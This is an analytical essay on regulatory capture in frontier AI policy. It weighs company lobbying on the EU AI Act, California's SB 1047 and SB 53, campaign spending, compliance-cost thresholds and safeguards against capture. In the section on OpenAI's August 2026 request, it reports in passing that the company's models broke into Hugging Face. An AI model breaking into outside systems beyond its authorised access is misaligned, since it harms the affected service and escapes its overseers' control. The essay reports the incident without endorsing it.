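A letter from 1892 illustrates the difference between predicting capture and proving it. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come to share the railroads' view. The letter proves only that one person with a stake in the matter predicted capture, though scholars have often cited it as proof that capture happened. A developer's enthusiasm for a new AI regulator is similarly limited evidence.

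Even well-known cases of capture can fail this test. Many writers believed that broadcasters had captured the Federal Radio Commission when it refused in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to radio stations. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, summarizes a study in which Moss and a colleague found no evidence that the broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

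Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it completely. A self-serving clause in the FRONTIER Act would therefore be a reason to fix the clause, but not necessarily to reject the bill.

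Companies can also capture policy by weakening it, which the two scholars call corrosive capture. They think this is now probably much more common than attempts to keep rivals out. People who accuse AI companies of capture usually mean the latter, so they may be missing the more common form.

Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one way to define the public interest is by the purposes Congress wrote into a statute. Congress has not yet passed a statute on frontier AI, so that measure is not available. For now, the question is whether companies are skewing the laws in their favor while legislators write them.

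### What people who watch the lobbying think

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports on 17 interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted in January and February 2024 about industry influence on American AI policy. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, and to people at universities, research organizations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with Europeans. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two researchers then classified the transcripts independently.

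| Way of influencing policy | What it means | Interviews that raised it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture | shaping research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
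| Status | using technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | influencing journalists and news outlets | 7 |

Most of the interviewees feared that industry would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One said that developers had not yet had enough commercial success to make that a goal. This reason no longer holds, since the largest developers now earn billions of dollars a year. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a good argument.

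The interviewees disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. One thought that some companies put public safety first. The former congressional staffer thought that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend money.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. The study is limited evidence either way, because the sample was small and not random, no developer gave its side, and the interviews took place before any American state had passed a frontier AI law. In addition, 15 of the 17 experts worried about agenda-setting, but that does not show how often it works.

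*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is more critical. It lists 27 ways in which companies and governments enable capture and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied these instances all favored weaker rules: that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it. But the paper describes tactics, and the researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

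### What each explanation predicts

A company that wants to shut out rivals should ask for different things from one that wants weak rules. A sincere company should differ from both:

| | Shutting out rivals | Weakening the rules | Sincere support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | smaller competitors as well | as few companies as possible | every developer of dangerous models, including itself |
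| Who writes the standards | officials who copy the leading companies' methods | the companies themselves | officials with their own expertise |
| Power to block a release | yes, if established companies can easily get approval | no | yes, including for its own models |
| State laws | replaced by one costly national system | replaced by a weak federal law or by nothing | replaced only by something at least as strong |
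| When a rule is about to bind | supports it and opposes exemptions for small companies | praises regulation in general but opposes this bill | supports it, or suggests changes that keep it effective |

Several of these predictions overlap. For example, a company might favor exempting start-ups out of fairness or because it finds a narrow law easier to accept. The last row deserves the most weight, because a company may give up a great deal by supporting a bill that is about to pass, whereas it gives up nothing by calling for regulation in general.

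### The record from Brussels to Sacramento

About a week after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said in London that OpenAI might have to leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. In June 2023, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the act. The company's white paper proposed a narrow reading of the rules for general-purpose systems and high-risk uses, and *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites it as an example of possible capture.

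OpenAI could reply that Altman wanted licences for much more powerful models in the future, while the European rules would have affected its existing products. That difference is real, but the company was still asking for strict rules where no bill existed and lighter ones where a law was coming, as the weakening explanation predicts.

The start-up Mistral went further. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become an adviser and shareholder, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from parts of the EU's AI Act. Small companies can therefore also try to shape rules in their own favor, and a politician who sides with a start-up against a large company is not necessarily siding with the public.

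The next test of developers' support for regulation was California's SB 1047, in 2024. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government, although Congress was far from passing a law. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to penalize a company before any harm had occurred. Lawmakers accepted much of this, and Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

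In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI already had an agreement with CAISI, so it could have met California's requirements without doing anything new. That agreement was also voluntary, so compliance with a binding state law would have depended on a promise the company could abandon.

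The European half of the proposal is easier to defend, because the EU code has many of the same requirements and writing two versions of one safety report doesn't improve safety. Lehane also wanted California to exempt smaller developers, because larger companies were "in a better position to bear" the cost. A company trying to shut out rivals would be unlikely to ask for that exemption.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before it became law. The essay *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* concluded that every American frontier company opposed strong regulation to some degree, and that all of them except Anthropic supported overriding state laws even without an adequate federal replacement.

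### Lobbyists and campaign money

The number of people lobbying in Washington on AI rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them, according to research that Wei and colleagues cite. That year, 77 per cent of high-level European Commission members' registered meetings about AI were with industry. These figures show that companies had much more access than anyone else, but not what the companies asked for. Some of that access also gives officials technical information they need.

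Campaign spending is better evidence of what companies and their owners want. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future campaigns against state AI rules and has pledged $5 million in the Florida governor's race, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

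OpenAI has been supporting some state bills in California and praises states for building a national standard. Meanwhile its president, Brockman, is helping to pay for a campaign against state regulation, though with his own money rather than the company's. The Next Web suggests that both can make sense if the aim is to choose which state rules survive.

Anthropic has funded the opposite side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is stronger evidence of sincerity than a blog post because it cost money and annoyed an administration that could hurt the company. It doesn't rule out self-interest, since Anthropic sells its models partly on its reputation for safety, and stricter rules might suit it better than they suit its rivals.

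Elon Musk, who founded xAI, spent about $250 million on groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. He has so many other business interests that this spending is weak evidence of his views on AI regulation. He also publicly supported SB 1047 when xAI was behind OpenAI and might have gained if its rivals slowed down.

### OpenAI's request in August 2026

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

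The article quoted only one outside expert, Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared. He said the new duties would push more costs onto "smaller upstarts" and could give OpenAI a regulatory moat. He also thought that increasingly advanced models might need these protections, and that "both of those statements can exist at the same time." Kimura may not be neutral, since his company sells systems for controlling AI and might gain customers if the law required more monitoring, but that does not make him wrong.

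His argument also depends on California later lowering SB 53's revenue threshold, which OpenAI was not reported to have requested. Most upstarts fall below the threshold, so they would not otherwise have to do the monitoring.

The timing of OpenAI's support for regulation fits more than one motive. The Hugging Face breach could easily have changed minds inside the company, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to look responsible to regulators and investors. OpenAI was also already paying for better safeguards, which it said had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would make its largest rivals pay for similar ones.

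OpenAI backed four more California bills in September. Two were the bills on assessors and auditors, and the others covered children's use of companion chatbots and screening against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Newsom had signed two of the four the day before OpenAI publicly backed them. Its public support for those two is therefore weak evidence of its motives, although it may have supported them privately earlier.

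### When rules would shut out rivals

Suppose that a law's safety framework, audits and incident reporting cost every covered company $20 million a year, whatever its size. That might pay for 40 staff at $300,000 each and $8 million of outside assessments. The figure is only an assumption, but it makes the effect of a threshold easy to see. With California's threshold of $500 million in revenue:

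| Company | Yearly revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large developer | $40 billion | $20 million | 0.05% |
| Company just above the threshold | $501 million | $20 million | 4% |
| Exempt start-up | $50 million | none | 0% |

The company just above the threshold spends about 80 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as the large developer does. If its profit margin were 10 per cent, compliance would take two-fifths of its profit. It would have been better off with $499 million in revenue, so it has a reason to grow more slowly or sell to a larger company. The start-up pays nothing now, but without the exemption it would pay 40 per cent of its revenue and might have to close.

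Revenue can be a misleading measure, though, because investors pay for much of AI development. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a company could enter the large tier with just over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, or about $17 million and $333 million a year. Compliance would cost more than the company's annual revenue, but only 6 per cent of its annual AI spending. An investor willing to spend a billion dollars on a laboratory would probably not withdraw because of that cost.

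The gap also shrinks when costs rise with the scale of the work. OpenAI says that its new safeguards need a meaningful amount of computing power. If monitoring added 1 per cent of AI spending to the fixed $20 million, the smaller laboratory would pay about 7 per cent of its AI spending, while a developer spending $20 billion a year would pay $220 million, or 1.1 per cent. The smaller laboratory's share would be about six times as large, compared with 60 times under the fixed cost alone.

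Delay could cost more than compliance. The same laboratory spends about $28 million a month on AI, so waiting two months for approval would cost it roughly $56 million before it sold anything. A large developer would dislike the wait too, but could keep selling its older models. A licensing law with few assessors and no deadline is therefore much more likely than a reporting law to protect established companies.

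Some rules could exclude a rival no matter how much it spent on compliance. If a law required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, no company could freely publish its model's weights. The rule might still be justified for a very dangerous model, but a company that sells access only through its own servers would lose little by supporting it, so legislators should treat that company's support with some caution.

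None of the main federal bills looks like an obvious attempt to keep small companies out. But officials could raise the July FRONTIER Act's thresholds and not lower them. This would give large companies a reason to lobby for increases, since each one would release some of them from their duties.

### The best replies on each side

A company can benefit from regulation without excluding start-ups, so critics can reasonably suspect capture even though companies mostly propose high thresholds. A company can support duties it already performs, leave out those it would find expensive, and get state laws overridden in exchange. The Next Web said that every item on OpenAI's September list was something a well-resourced laboratory already does. If that is right, a law based on the list would require little change from OpenAI, would make it look responsible, and might head off stricter rules. Wei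 and colleagues give a poor federal policy that overrides state policies as an example of a captured outcome.

Defenders can reply that existing practice is a reasonable place to start because legislators can see that it is feasible. A legal duty is also more reliable than a voluntary practice, which a company can drop under commercial pressure. And a law binds competitors with weaker practices, such as xAI, whose safety framework is bare-bones.

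Defenders also respond to the suspicion that companies want rules to hold back their rivals. If slowing down alone puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, as Adam Schiff argued in October, a developer can sincerely want a rule that it would not follow unless its rivals had to. The rule would then be meant to hold back every rival, which may be in the public interest.

Some doubts about sincerity apply to the critics too. Wei and colleagues warn that companies' accusations of capture sometimes seem self-serving, citing Andreessen Horowitz as one example. The firm invests in start-ups that would benefit from light regulation. An investor who says a safety bill would shield established companies from competition may be right, but has as much reason to exaggerate as the company that supports the bill.

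A self-interested proposal can also be good policy. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont supported international limits on the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The limits still protected the ozone layer. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a profit motive is not capture unless policy moves away from the public interest. Conversely, a developer that sincerely fears catastrophe could still write a bad law, especially if it assumed its own way of measuring danger was the right one.

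### How the companies differ

**OpenAI's** record until 2025 fits the weakening explanation best. It asked for regulation in general, then opposed or tried to soften the rules that were about to bind it in Europe and California. Its requests to spare small developers count against the theory that it mainly wanted to shut out rivals. Its position changed in 2026, when it asked for compulsory testing, monitoring and duties that would have covered its worst incident, but it still wanted the final decision on releasing a model. Supporting a bill that let officials stop one of its own launches would be much better evidence of sincerity than publishing more principles.

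**Anthropic** has accepted more regulation. It supported SB 53 before it passed, opposed the moratorium on state laws and said the government should be able to block dangerous models. But in 2024 it asked California to drop a regulator, and its draft bill of October 2026 made a suspension harder to obtain than its June framework had suggested. Its wish to involve a judge is understandable after the June export controls, but a company would also want this if it had decided that the power it once recommended would harm its business too much.

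Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published less detailed plans for federal law, so there is less to compare with their conduct. Google and Meta both objected to SB 1047, which fits the weakening explanation, but a company can sincerely object to a particular bill. Musk supported SB 1047, but xAI's compliance with SB 53 has been thin, which suggests that an owner's opinion is a poor guide to how the company will behave once a law applies to it.

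The best candidates for capture so far are cases in which a rule became weaker after companies objected. New York dropped a ban on releasing high-risk models, and Trump scaled back an AI security order before signing it in June 2026, both reportedly after pressure from industry. But there is no proof that the objections caused most of the change, or that the stronger rules would have served the public better. The second is hard to prove while experts still disagree about how dangerous the models are.

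### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The most basic protection against capture is a regulator that can understand what it regulates without depending on companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how officials who know how little they know ask for help from the dominant companies, which have an interest in the answer. Moss and Carpenter cite research by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar on three public health agencies, including the FDA, that had developed their own scientific expertise and were more independent of industry than the federal agency that regulates gun dealers. Although this research compares only a few agencies and is not an experiment, it supports giving CAISI enough money to run tests that developers have not designed.

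Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A regulator that couldn't hire them would lack expertise, but without restrictions, its staff could write rules for their next employer. Wei and colleagues recommend better salaries, conflict-of-interest reviews by people who understand the AI industry, and limits on the jobs officials can take after they leave. An AI policy brief from Mila, a research institute in Montreal, warns that borrowing experts through secondments also raises concerns about the revolving door, and that advisory councils depend on choosing the right members.

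Private assessors need protection because the developer pays them. Good evidence on this problem comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to a random half of the factories in their study. A central fund paid these auditors, and inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model, but the incentive problem is the same. Anthropic's suggestions of random assignment and a common fund are therefore better supported by evidence than the FRONTIER Act's approach, in which each developer chooses and pays its assessor.

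Open procedures also offer some protection against capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to see whether companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations supplied more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture an agency.

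That is reassuring about notice and comment, but the study could not cover private meetings or phone calls, and it counted evidence without measuring whose advice officials followed. Publishing a record of those meetings and calls would help fill the gap, but most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough by itself.

State officials can provide another check. Susan Webb Yackee studied rulemaking at the Department of Transportation and found that comments from state and local officials were a useful counterweight to business. Congress could also divide powers between several regulators, since a company would find it harder to win over all of them. But Moss and Carpenter point out that splitting up a complex subject may leave each agency with too few experts and make it more dependent on industry. Leaving stricter state laws in force avoids some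 of this problem. A developer that weakened the federal rules would still have to comply with California's, and CAISI would not have to share its scientists with other regulators.

An AI regulator could also face pressure from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It argues that the greater concern is lawyers, health care companies, media companies and others whose income AI threatens, since they might use a central regulator to slow AI down. A narrow mandate would make that harder, because a regulator that can act only on catastrophic risk would have no authority to restrict cheap AI legal advice to protect lawyers' income.

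Courts and the White House's regulatory office, OIRA, can catch a rule that has no good evidence behind it. They are much less useful when an agency has given in to industry by doing nothing, since a court usually needs a decision to review and someone with the right to sue. The legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz have proposed that OIRA examine agencies' failures to act as well as their rules. For AI, such reviews would depend heavily on the President, because OIRA works for a White House that may itself have asked the agency to hold back.

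Press coverage can pressure both agencies and Congress. In a study of the early twentieth century, lawmakers were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after journalists exposed a problem. Mine safety regulators have also been more aggressive after well-publicized disasters. Journalists can create this pressure only if they can find out what went wrong, and in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. A law requiring CAISI to publish them, with dangerous details removed, would let outsiders check whether the government had ignored its own scientists.
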